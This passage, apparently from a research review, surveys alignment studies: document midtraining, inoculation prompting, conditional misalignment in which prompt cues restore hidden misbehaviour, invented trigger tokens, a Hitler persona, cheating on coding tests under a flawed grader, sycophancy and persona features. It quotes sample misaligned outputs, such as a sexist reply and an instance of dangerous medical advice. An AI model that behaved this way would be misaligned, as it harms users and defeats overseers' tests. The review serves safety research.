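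The study also tested rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. The documents contained all seven of the charter's clauses, but the fine-tuning examples illustrated only five. The two largest models followed those five perfectly, whether they had trained on the charter documents or on unrelated ones. On the other two clauses, the charter documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in the other. The improvement shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. Some apparent learning from explanations may therefore be learning from examples inside the documents.

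They also studied models fine-tuned on code in Python 4, an imaginary programming language in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". The code used four of the language's rules, and after fine-tuning, the models followed four other rules, which the code didn't demonstrate, less often than before. This resembles how the preschoolers stopped looking for further functions after a complete lesson, but forgetting would have the same effect.

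The documents also had less influence when reinforcement learning replaced supervised fine-tuning. In one model, charter documents raised the rate of charter-following by 34% after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning on the same ambiguous task. When the model could reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter and then gave the job to the cheapest crew.

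### Believing a document and acting on it

One possible explanation is that the models don't really believe what the documents tell them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested this by teaching models false facts, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F. Models trained on documents about the cakes used the wrong temperature when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs, and stuck to it when another model argued with them. Models that had only read the claim in a prompt abandoned it much more easily. But training on documents worked poorly for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a new law of gravity. A developer's real purpose is usually believable, so this limit may matter little when the documents are honest.

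A second flaw is that models can fail to learn negations in training. Baines and colleagues cite *Negation Neglect*, a May 2026 study of this problem by Mayne, McKinney and others. People often explain a purpose by saying what they don't want. If a model trained on "the shop does not want its assistant to be curt" and lost the "not", the document would teach it the opposite of what the author intended.

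A model can also believe what the documents say without acting on it. Google DeepMind researchers used documents to teach Gemini 3 Flash a list of good traits, and early versions could recall the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The team worked for weeks without a useful result, often damaging the model's other abilities, before the documents began to help on most of the team's safety tests. The most effective version of the documents also explained how to weigh the traits against one another and when not to apply them. The team suspects these explanations helped but didn't test them separately.

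The most discouraging result comes from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). Researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of documents about AIs that chose well, and another on documents about AIs that chose badly. Both copies then learned to reason through mathematics and coding problems. On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the first copy gave better answers, as expected. On more realistic conversations, the two mostly did equally well, and both matched or beat a copy trained on neither set of documents. On agentic tasks, all three did about the same on average.

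If good and bad examples of AI conduct help equally, the content of the documents can't be what helped. OpenAI suggests that either kind may make questions of alignment more prominent to the model. But the experiment didn't test whether reasons change what a model learns from examples. The later training included only maths, code and similar questions, with no safety training, so there were no examples of good conduct for the documents to explain. Kutasov and colleagues followed their documents with training on how to behave, which may be why the benefit lasted.

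### Whose reasons the documents give

In most of these experiments, the documents give the assistant's own reasons for its attitudes. It likes cream cheese because it values affordable things, and it accepts being replaced because it has thought about impermanence. A model spec comes from a developer, but a model could learn from it what the assistant is like without learning why anyone would train it on conversations about cheese. Marks and colleagues think training selects a character for the Assistant, so they would expect such documents to work. They recommend adding admirable AI characters to training data.

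Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that when the model stops acting as the Claude character, it falls back on what it learned in pre-training about how AIs behave in stories. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. A model can evidently learn about a character from a document without fully adopting it.

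The documents in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* come closer to stating a developer's purpose. They introduce an invented word for a quarantine in which AIs may misbehave so that researchers can study the results. In one document, an assistant tells a man with jaw pain and a heavy left arm to take ibuprofen and rest. A note then explains that outside quarantine the assistant would have sent him to a hospital, and that safety researchers deliberately recorded the answer.

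A model with 120 billion weights read such documents and was then trained on harmful advice, with a system prompt saying that it was in quarantine. When later tested without that prompt, it misbehaved on 17% of broader tests, compared with 41% for a model that had the same training prompts but not the documents. The invented word therefore protected the model mainly because of what the documents had taught it. However, an ordinary inoculation prompt worked about as well, and the result did not hold up reliably in a smaller and a larger model from the same family. The documents say both that researchers wanted the bad answers and that the assistant is good outside quarantine, and either statement could explain the protection.

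Some of Anthropic's documents could help separate the two. Kutasov and colleagues wrote some saying that Anthropic wants Claude to have a certain trait, others that Claude tends to have it, and others that Claude prefers to act that way. They used these to compare documents with chats, and found documents better for teaching facts about the constitution. Researchers could vary what the documents say about Anthropic's wishes while keeping the description of Claude's character the same, as in the experiment proposed earlier with a contractor's insecure code.

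## When the stated reason works as a trigger

A model fine-tuned on flawed code for a security class may give harmless answers to ordinary questions only because the questions don't mention a class. In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues reported that many models that had looked safe gave misaligned answers again when the standard questions included cues from the training data. They call this conditional misalignment, meaning misaligned behaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the training context.

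A model can learn a trigger even when the training data gives no stated reason. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. But when a system prompt asked for each answer inside a snippet of Python, the rate rose to 22.3% in a model whose data was only 20% insecure code. The researchers also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless recipes without fish. This model behaved well towards someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

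Anyone who read those recipes would also conclude that the cook is dangerous around fish, so conditional behaviour alone is not evidence against inference. The better evidence is which prompts bring the behaviour back after training with a stated reason. If the model understood the reason, the behaviour should return on prompts where that reason applies, whereas if it learned a trigger, similar wording should be enough to bring the behaviour back.

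### A class that wants correct answers

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 seven times on the educational data, in which users ask for code that intentionally contains vulnerabilities. They then put the standard questions inside similar text, in which the user is preparing materials for a class and a closing note says that the answer "does not intentionally contain errors" and is for legitimate purposes only. Misaligned answers rose from almost none to 7.1%. One model, asked about gender roles this way, replied that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the added text. GPT-4o, the main model in the original study, reached only 0.3%.

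The cue contradicts the training prompts on the crucial point, because this teacher wants an answer without deliberate errors. A model that had understood why the students needed flawed code would have no reason to answer badly here. But the model may have learned only that teachers want examples of bad work, and ignored the note. A sexist answer would then be one such example. The experiment can't rule this out, because the added text copies several features of the training prompts at once, including the class, a placeholder for the answer and the line about legitimate purposes.

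The stated reason made a large difference even with the cue present. In a repeat of the experiment with about 4,500 of the coding tasks, models trained without a reason gave misaligned answers 64.1% of the time when the question mentioned a class, compared with 8.0% for models trained on the same code with the reason. If the reason had only made the misbehaviour depend on a trigger, the cue would probably have brought back more of it, although a closer copy of the training prompts might do so.

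### Never adopt any unexpected characters

The clearest evidence against the idea that models respond to the meaning of the stated reason comes from training on personal answers that match Hitler's biography. This training led GPT-4.1 to call itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question included the tag instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten more models on the same data with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", then tested them with the tag instruction but no system prompt. The inoculation failed in one model. Of the other nine, four never called themselves Hitler and three did so at most 1% of the time.

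When the researchers restored the training prompt, these nine models called themselves Hitler almost every time. The prompt doesn't produce this answer by itself, since adding it to models trained without it lowered their rate from 31% to zero. Still, the answer's return under the training prompt could fit any account of inoculation. Hitler is an unexpected character, so a model may answer as Hitler when a user asks for one.

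Prompts with a different meaning are a better test. Let $f(p)$ be how often the model claims to be Hitler under system prompt $p$. Suppose the model had put its strange answers down to the user's wish for an unexpected character. An instruction never to adopt one makes that wish less likely than no instruction at all, so the rates should follow the order

$$f(\text{never adopt}) \leq f(\text{no prompt}) < f(\text{adopt})$$

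A model that responds to wording should put the first two the other way round, because the prohibition shares most of its words with the training prompt:

$$f(\text{no prompt}) < f(\text{never adopt}) \leq f(\text{adopt})$$

The results fit the second order. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" made the model adopt the Hitler persona again at substantial rates, as did some apparently unrelated prompts that shared only a few words with the original. Telling the model to adopt the character of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant also increased misaligned answers. The model behaved like a clerk who writes letters in Spanish on Monday at her manager's request, then switches to Spanish on Tuesday when he says "no Spanish today, please".

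GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code and inoculated with the prompt about a malicious, evil assistant also gave misaligned answers when the system prompt described them as truth-seeking, or as direct and honest. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models trained on secure code. These prompts have little in common with the training prompt except that they open with the same words and describe the assistant.

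The exact rates call for some caution, because under "When roleplaying, be funny!", some inoculated models never claimed to be Hitler while others did so 90% of the time. That prompt also raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models without inoculation, whose answers varied across system prompts with no clear pattern. The effect on broader behaviour was much weaker. Inoculated models gave misaligned answers to 6% of the standard questions without a system prompt and 13% with the training prompt, compared with 11% for models without inoculation.

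### A famous person from the twentieth century

A second inoculation prompt gave nearly the opposite result on the same data. It told the model to answer personal questions as "a well-known 20th-century person" might have. Models trained with this prompt never claimed to be Hitler when there was no system prompt, but they did in 90% of answers when given the training prompt. Some rewordings also triggered the claim, including one that asked for answers "in the manner of a notable figure from the 20th century", which has few words in common with the original. But the original prompt no longer triggered it when only "well-known" or only "20th-century" was deleted.

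This time the persona depended on the prompt's meaning. Hitler is a fairly likely guess for a famous person from the twentieth century, but an unlikely one for an ordinary person of that time or a famous person from any period. Some prompts that did not bring back the name still raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 13%, so the models were not perfectly specific. Dubiński and colleagues treat the two prompts as examples of what can happen and don't claim to know which result is typical.

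One possible explanation is that the prompts differ in how likely they make the training answers. An unexpected character could be a pirate or a talking toaster, so a model given the first prompt is unlikely to name Wagner as its favourite composer. Training has to create the association between that prompt and the answers, and similar prompts may then produce the same answers. The second prompt limits the possibilities to a few hundred people, so the model can rely more on its existing understanding of the words. Researchers could test this by measuring the probability of the answers under each prompt before training.

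### Training on the model's own answers

If that explanation is right, a prompt should become a weaker trigger when the training answers are ones the model would already give under it. On-policy data, meaning responses written by the model being trained, comes close to this. Dubiński and colleagues collected obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, such as the claim that Mars is the eleventh planet from the Sun. The system prompt said that the model answers trivia incorrectly and handles everything else truthfully and helpfully. GPT-4.1 wrote one set of answers under this prompt and Qwen3-32B wrote another. Because a model learns almost nothing from exactly what it already says, the researchers discarded every answer containing a word that begins with "a", to leave the model something to learn.

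Under the training prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% of the time after training on Qwen's. After training on its own answers, it showed no misalignment under a prompt with the opposite meaning, which said that the model gives correct answers to trivia questions.

| Model in training | Training data | Cue at test time | Another model's answers | Its own answers |
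|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Wrong trivia answers | Training prompt | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Wrong trivia answers | Training prompt | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Wrong trivia answers | Training prompt | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code for a class | Mention of a class | 8.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Bad security advice for a class | Mention of a class | 11.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Bad security advice for a class | Mention of a class | 3.3% | 1.3% |

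The security advice is evidence against the idea that a model's own bad answers are just milder than another model's. When the training requests gave no reason for the bad advice, GPT-4.1 became misaligned on 76.8% of the standard questions after training on its own advice, compared with 56.3% after training on Qwen's. Yet its own advice did no measurable harm once the requests explained it.

The researchers also gathered wrong trivia answers from five models and sorted them into five levels by how surprising they were to the model being trained. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained with the inoculation prompt, it gave misaligned answers under that prompt 0.2% of the time at the least surprising level, 8.7% at the fourth level and 7.4% at the fifth. Without the prompt in training, the rate was between 17.9% and 24.9% at every level. Qwen3-32B, which seems to be an exception in the table, showed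 the same pattern when the answers were sorted this way, with its rate rising from 2.7% at the first level to 15.8% at the fourth.

These results favour the account based on surprise, because a model that has little left to learn also has little to associate with the prompt. Every answer in these sets is a confident falsehood that the prompt asked for. On an account based on inferred intentions, the request could fully explain the answers, so that they don't count against the assistant, but it is hard to see why one model's way of saying something false should reveal worse intentions than another's.

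Written reasoning can help in a similar way. When a model reasons before it gives a wrong trivia answer, it may write that the user wants an incorrect one, which repeats the excuse inside the response. Dubiński and colleagues had Qwen3-32B write such reasoning and trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on the results. Under the training prompt, DeepSeek gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time, compared with 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning but kept the final answers. Both rates are far below the 18.4% in the table, but the answers behind that figure were at most eight words long, while these had at least 20, so the drop from 18.4% may have other causes. Training Qwen3-32B on DeepSeek's reasoning didn't help, as the rate was 17.0%, compared with 15–16% without reasoning.

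These two factors may explain why inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in Anthropic's production training, where the model learned from its own responses and reasoned before giving them. Dubiński and colleagues point out that inoculation did not prevent misalignment when Anthropic instead added the prompt to finished transcripts and then fine-tuned on them.

### An invented word for quarantine

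An English inoculation prompt overlaps with many other prompts, so a developer might prefer a word that nobody else uses. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* tests this with an invented word for a quarantine in which AIs may misbehave. The word is a single new token, so the model can't infer its meaning from letters or familiar word parts and has to learn it from documents it is trained on before fine-tuning.

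To test how much the token's meaning contributes, the researchers wrote other documents in which the same token stood for something harmless. In one set, an AI in quarantine relates every question to baking, in another it relates every question to the Golden Gate Bridge, and in a third, quarantine doesn't change its behaviour. After fine-tuning on harmful advice, the documents about unsafe behaviour reduced bad advice by about 32 percentage points and broader misalignment by about 20, while the harmless documents reduced them by 9 and 13 points. The described danger therefore accounts for most of the reduction in bad advice, but only about a third of the reduction in broader misalignment. In reinforcement learning, the harmless documents generally failed to protect the model.

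Wanted habits still carried over. Without the token, models trained on harmful advice written in German gave less harmful advice but still answered in German. If the token had become a trigger for everything in the training data, the models would have stopped answering in German too.

The token nevertheless became a trigger for the harmful advice. When the researchers put it in the system prompt, misalignment rose to about the same level in every model, including those whose documents said that quarantine changes nothing. If those models had relied on their documents, they would have behaved the same with and without the token.

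English words could also trigger the misalignment. Under a plain system prompt, 17% of answers to the broader questions were misaligned. This rose to 27% when the prompt said the assistant was in sandbox mode, 33% for simulation mode and 37% for quarantine mode. Before the harmful fine-tuning, the rate was 2% under all four prompts. The new token contains no English letters, so the models must have connected it with these words through its meaning or how people use it. However, the phrase "in ... mode" may have contributed, since it also appeared in training. A comparison with an unrelated phrase, such as "lunch mode", would have helped to test this.

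The models were much more sensitive to related words than to "not". After reinforcement learning, the researchers told three models that they were *not* in quarantine. One misbehaved on both sets of test questions. Another still gave risky advice but was less misaligned on the broader questions, and the third misbehaved less on both sets but didn't stop entirely. Whether a model misbehaves seems to depend more on the prompt's topic than on its literal meaning, as it did with the instruction never to adopt unexpected characters.

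A separate experiment produced an unplanned trigger. The researchers rewarded models for giving dangerous advice while obeying formatting rules, such as a ban on exclamation marks. Later, without the token, the models that had read about quarantine misbehaved more when a question came with formatting rules, although nothing in the documents connects quarantine with punctuation.

### Examples of what to do without the request

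In ordinary inoculation, the request comes before every example, so the data never shows how the model should behave when the request is absent. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, address this with stratified inoculation prompting. They assume a developer can find a few clean examples, which have the wanted trait without the unwanted one. In their main experiments, 5% of the examples are clean, and these are repeated until they make up 25% of training. The clean examples come with neutral prompts, unrelated statements or negated versions of the request, while the rest keep the request.

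Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried this on six combinations of traits, such as writing in French and in capitals. In all six, when the prompt didn't ask for the unwanted trait, the models showed it less often than models trained with ordinary inoculation. This held even for kinds of prompt that the clean examples had not used. Repeating the same clean examples just as often, but with the request in front of them, worked less well. The models therefore learned something from the prompt each example was paired with, as well as from the examples themselves.

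*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* compares several methods on dangerous advice about extreme sports. The wanted trait is a sentence or two of historical background. Each cell in the table gives results for a Qwen, a Gemma and an OLMo model, in that order, and danger is scored from 0 to 1.

| Prompt during training | Danger under prompts that don't ask for it | Answers with historical background |
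|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 / 0.77 / 0.43 | 90% / 95% / 50% |
| One fixed request for dangerous advice | 0.29 / 0.19 / 0.42 | 19% / 14% / 26% |
| Many rewordings of the request | 0.65 / 0.22 / 0.56 | 72% / 23% / 45% |
| Fixed request, plus clean examples under other prompts | 0.14 / 0.12 / 0.24 | 96% / 77% / 49% |

The fixed request was only for dangerous advice, yet it also removed most of the historical remarks. The request doesn't explain a remark about who invented the bungee cord, so a model that dropped only the behavior the request explained should have kept making such remarks. Rewording the request brought back both the historical remarks and the dangerous advice in Qwen and OLMo, but hardly at all in Gemma. In two of the three models, then, much of the effect came from using one fixed piece of text, as the trigger account predicts.

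In up to half of the training examples that contained the request, Dymkiewicz and colleagues also replaced the unwanted response with a clean one. The wording of the request stayed the same, and a request for capitals is just as clear when half of the examples ignore it. But the finished models complied less, roughly in proportion to the share of clean responses. The models seem to have learned how often the behaviour follows this text, and its plain meaning did not override that.

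Clean examples under negated prompts directly teach a model what it failed to work out in the Hitler experiment. This makes the method useful, but its success is weak evidence that models understand the request, because someone who understood it would not need to be shown that the opposite instruction has a different result.

### A token that users cannot type

Stratified inoculation leaves the request itself as a working trigger, and anyone can type an English sentence. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* replaces the request with a new token, then removes the token before release. First, the researchers take about 1,000 pairs of answers, one with the unwanted trait and one without, and teach the token's meaning through questions such as which of two answers contains more of it. This adjusts only two vectors, $e_z$, through which the model reads the token, and $u_z$, through which it writes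 it. Apart from a penalty that keeps the vectors to a normal length, the loss for a question $q$ with answer $a$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(e_z, u_z) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{\theta, e_z, u_z}(a \mid q)\big]$$

The weights $\theta$ stay fixed at this stage. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the harmful examples, using the token as the whole system prompt, and on clean examples, using other prompts.

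A two-by-two comparison separates the effect of the label's meaning from the effect of whether a user can type it. The figures are averages over sports and financial advice in three models.

| Label on the harmful examples | Danger under prompts that don't ask for it | Misaligned when a user types the English request |
|---|---|---|
| English request | 0.126 | 17.9% |
| English request, after training on the pairs | 0.123 | 25.7% |
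| New token, meaning not taught | 0.152 | 2.0% |
| New token, meaning taught | 0.129 | 1.8% |

Teaching the model the token's meaning reduced the danger only slightly, and the difference was clear in only three of the six combinations of model and subject. When the training data includes clean examples for contrast, a label with no particular meaning provides most of the protection. The account based on surprise doesn't easily explain these results either. In Qwen, before the harmful fine-tuning, the English request multiplied the odds of a reckless answer over a safe one by at least 50, while the taught token multiplied them by 2 to 5. If the label worked only by making the harmful answers less surprising, the English request should have protected the model much better than the token did.

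Teaching the token's meaning also made it harder to replace with ordinary text. The untaught token began as a copy of the word "thing", and in Qwen and Gemma, typing "thing" brought the dangerous advice back almost as strongly as the token itself. A token that started from random numbers did little better, since typing the letter "z" brought back some of the dangerous advice in Qwen. The taught token had no such easy substitute on sports and finance, though some typed descriptions still worked on medical advice. Either way, the behaviour remains in the weights and returns when the researchers put the token back.

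The method failed on agreement with users' wrong answers. With no request in the prompt, the Qwen model agreed with a wrong answer 27% of the time, compared with 18% after stratified inoculation and 30% without inoculation. The model agreed even without the token or anything like it in the prompt, so removing the token made no difference.

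## How far a learned behaviour spreads, and what it depends on inside the model

ChatGPT lets users choose a personality, and until March 2026 one of the choices was "Nerdy". Its system prompt described a playful, wise AI mentor who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to the training for this personality. After the launch of GPT-5.1, "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often, and "gremlin" 52% more often. The habit grew with later models. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as in ChatGPT's other responses.

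The cause was a reward meant to encourage the nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to be higher for answers that mentioned a goblin or gremlin than for other answers to the same problem. OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as training went on, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it.

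The same proportion is not the same amount. If goblins went from 1% to 3% of answers with the prompt, they might have gone from 0.01% to 0.03% without it. This is what would happen if training had raised the model's score for the word by a fixed amount $\delta$ everywhere. The odds of a goblin in any context $c$ would then grow by the same factor:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(c)}{1 - p_{\text{after}}(c)} = e^{\delta}\,\frac{p_{\text{before}}(c)}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(c)}$$

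The Nerdy prompt would still make goblins far more likely, as it did before, but training would have taught the model nothing about which contexts they belong in.

Reusing model outputs as training data made the habit worse. Answers that a model writes during reinforcement learning can end up in the examples for later supervised fine-tuning, which then teaches the rewarded habit again. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but too late for GPT-5.5, so it added an instruction to the model's coding tool to avoid mentioning such creatures.

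This is a case history, and nobody trained a second copy of these models without the Nerdy reward, so other changes in training may have contributed. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask more questions about fantasy games, so tracking the same model with and without the prompt during training gives better evidence than the counts from users. It shows that rewarding a behaviour under one prompt doesn't confine it to that prompt. A human employee who got praise for mentioning goblins only while playing the nerdy mentor would probably save them for that role. The model evidently made little use of the prompt as a clue to what OpenAI wanted, although the prompt asked only for playfulness and didn't explain the goblins.

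### Distance from the default persona

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on goblin mentions and three other behaviours: reasoning briefly, agreeing with users about maths, and cheating on coding tests. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each behaviour with each of 15 system prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned models. Every example in a training run began with the same system prompt. Some prompts were bland, like "You are a helpful assistant." Others described an amnesiac, a merchant or a cyborg, and one was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

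Let $B(s; s_{\text{tr}})$ be how often a model trained under prompt $s_{\text{tr}}$ shows the behaviour under prompt $s$. Zhao and colleagues define narrowness as the rate under the training prompt minus the average rate under a set $S$ of other prompts, leaving out any that ask for the behaviour:

$$\Delta(s_{\text{tr}}) = B(s_{\text{tr}}; s_{\text{tr}}) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} B(s; s_{\text{tr}})$$

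A model scores about 64 for narrowness if it mentions goblins in 64% of answers under its training prompt and almost never elsewhere, and 0 if it mentions them equally often everywhere. By this measure, ChatGPT's goblin mentions hardly spread. If 10% of its Nerdy answers had mentioned goblins, OpenAI's figures would imply a rate of about 0.13% in the rest, and a narrowness score of nearly 10 out of a possible 10. OpenAI was comparing relative increases, so "spread" can mean different things in the two reports.

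The researchers suspected that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it enacts without instructions, and that this persona influences its behaviour under every other prompt. They had trained Qwen3-4B, with no system prompt, to accept harmful requests. When a system prompt then told it to refuse them, it still accepted 26.2%, down from 100%. The original model accepted none under the same prompt. If a training prompt evokes a persona close to the default, fine-tuning should change what the two personas share, and the behaviour should spread to other prompts. If it evokes a very different character, the behaviour should stay confined to the training prompt.

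To measure distance before training, they ran 10,000 web texts through the model behind each prompt and averaged the hidden states at the last token. With $\mu(s)$ for this average and $s_0$ for the default prompt, the distance is

$$d(s) = 1 - \cos\big(\mu(s), \mu(s_0)\big)$$

averaged over a band of middle layers. Prompts further from the default did produce narrower learning, with a mean correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. Squaring these suggests that distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in one model and a third in the other. The rank correlations were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47, and each behaviour supplied only 15 points per model. Zhao and colleagues themselves treat distance as a rough guide to which prompts will confine a behaviour better than others.

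It is also debatable whether the distance measures a persona. One of the 15 prompts is a jumble of random words and symbols that describes no persona, but the formula still assigns it a "persona vector". The vector includes every effect the prompt has on how the model processes a web page, including changes of topic or language.

Zhao and colleagues used activation patching to find where in the model the learned behaviour arises. They ran a fine-tuned model and replaced its hidden states at one layer with those of the original model on the same input. If the behaviour becomes rarer, the replaced states were helping to produce it. They patched either the system prompt or the tokens that open the assistant's turn, and these opening tokens are the same in every conversation. Patching the system prompt reduced the behaviour more than patching the opening tokens in models where it had stayed narrow,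 and the reverse held in models where it had spread. In a model trained to cheat as a "helpful assistant", for instance, patching the opening tokens at layer 16 cut cheating from 72% to 46%.

### Moving a prompt closer to the default

A correlation across 15 prompts doesn't establish that distance itself affects how far a behaviour spreads, because distance may only accompany something else that does. To test this, Zhao and colleagues changed the distance of one prompt, the playful mentor. Before teaching the model any of the behaviours, they trained it to answer web texts under that prompt either as it would have answered them with no prompt or as it would have under some other persona. Lower narrowness in the table means wider spread.

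| Training beforehand | Distance from default | Narrowness: goblins | Narrowness: agreeing | Narrowness: cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor answers like the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor answers like the amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Mentor answers like an angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Mentor answers like a competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
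| An unrelated persona answers like the amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Moving the mentor close to the default made cheating spread completely. The goblin behaviour mostly did not spread, even though the distance had shrunk by 90%. The control in the last row left the distance almost unchanged but still lowered the narrowness of agreeing by nine points, so some of the change in that column comes from additional training of any kind.

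The first row makes ChatGPT's behaviour harder to explain, because goblin mentions stayed confined to the training prompt even when that prompt was the opening of the one OpenAI used. ChatGPT may have differed because a commercial model goes through many more stages of training. Zhao and colleagues found that first training a behaviour without a system prompt made later training under other prompts spread further. Training on goblins under a persona prompt alone left the rate of goblin mentions outside that prompt at 0.4%, but after a first stage without a system prompt, the same training raised that rate from 46.4% to 68.0%. Training one behaviour first could also make a different one spread further. After a first stage on goblins, the narrowness of agreeing with users fell from 20.7 to 7.4.

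The same idea suggests a way to keep a behaviour in its place. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty to the loss for any change in how the model answers under the default prompt:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta; s_{\text{tr}}) + w\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_0(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_0$ is the original model, $f_\theta$ is the model being trained, $w$ is the weight of the penalty, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ. In Qwen trained on goblins under a "helpful assistant" prompt, the penalty cut the average rate of the trained behaviour under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly.

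In reinforcement learning on coding problems with a flawed grader, a version of the penalty nearly eliminated cheating instead of only confining it. Ordinary training produced cheating in 42–55% of answers, depending on the test prompt, including 53.6% under a prompt that forbade it. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2% under every test prompt. An inoculation prompt that described the loophole left it at 23–45%. The penalty also allowed accuracy under the training prompt to rise from 38.0% to 44.2%, close to the 45.4% from ordinary training.

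The penalty applied only under the default prompt, but it also worked under the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the model less likely to try the cheat at all, and reinforcement learning can't reward behaviour the model never tries.

### Context without purpose

These results offer an alternative explanation for much of the evidence about stated reasons. A prompt might protect a model by moving it far from its default persona during training, regardless of what the prompt implies about anyone's motives. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" presumably moves the model a long way, and it kept insecure code from causing broad misalignment. A sentence saying that users often ask for code did not prevent the misalignment, and it presumably leaves the model close to its default. "You are Alice" had no effect until earlier training had given Alice her own language,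 which would also have moved her away from the default.

Distance also explains some cases where the trigger explanation fails. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama on 6,000 conversations of risky financial advice, each headed by an arbitrary line such as "The session number is 849172." The model gave misaligned answers to 57.1% of general questions with the line and 48.8% under other prompts, a smaller gap than we would expect if any fixed text could serve as a trigger. A session number gives little information about who is speaking. Opening with "You are a homunculus" confined the behaviour better, with misaligned answers to 67.0% of questions with that line and 27.7% under other prompts.

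The owl experiment is harder to explain by distance from the default assistant. A prompt about loving owls protected the model, but one about loving birds did not. The bird prompt is probably not much closer to the default assistant than the owl prompt, though nobody has measured this. The two prompts may differ more in how well they predict the training responses.

Distance from the default is harder to apply to the educational requests, because they come from the user and the system prompt never changes. Zhao and colleagues studied only system prompts, so they did not test whether distance has the same effect when the context comes from the user's request. A fair test would compare requests for insecure code that are equally far from the default by their measure, one with an innocent reason and one with a sinister reason. If misalignment spread equally from both, the reason would have no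 effect separate from distance.

### Directions for a toxic character

Distance can say how far a persona is from the default, but not what sort of persona it is. OpenAI researchers approached that question with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j, \quad \text{with most } a_j = 0$$

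Each direction $d_j$, or feature, tends to be active on one kind of text, and $a_j$ is how active it is. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on part of GPT-4o's pre-training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in several fields and looked for the features whose activity had risen most on 44 test questions. Then they steered the original model with each of these features, as in the birdhouse experiment.

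The strongest result came from a feature named "toxic persona", which in ordinary text is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Its activity also separated the misaligned models from the others without error. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the feature was already more active, though the misalignment score was still zero.

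Several other leading features relate to sarcasm. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had a more active feature for sarcasm in fiction, and gave more absurd answers, than models trained on subtly wrong advice. This makes sense if fine-tuning selects whichever character would give the trained answers, as the persona selection model proposes. Someone who tells a patient never to see a doctor is more likely to be joking than someone who confidently gives a slightly wrong dose.

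*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. In one Gemma model, steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Features drawn at random from the same list almost never had such an effect.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found stories of villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did. The Assistant may take on a villain's traits only when the model is trained to answer as the villain, not just to continue a text about one. But the pairs were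 also phrased by a language model, and the researchers can't tell which difference mattered.

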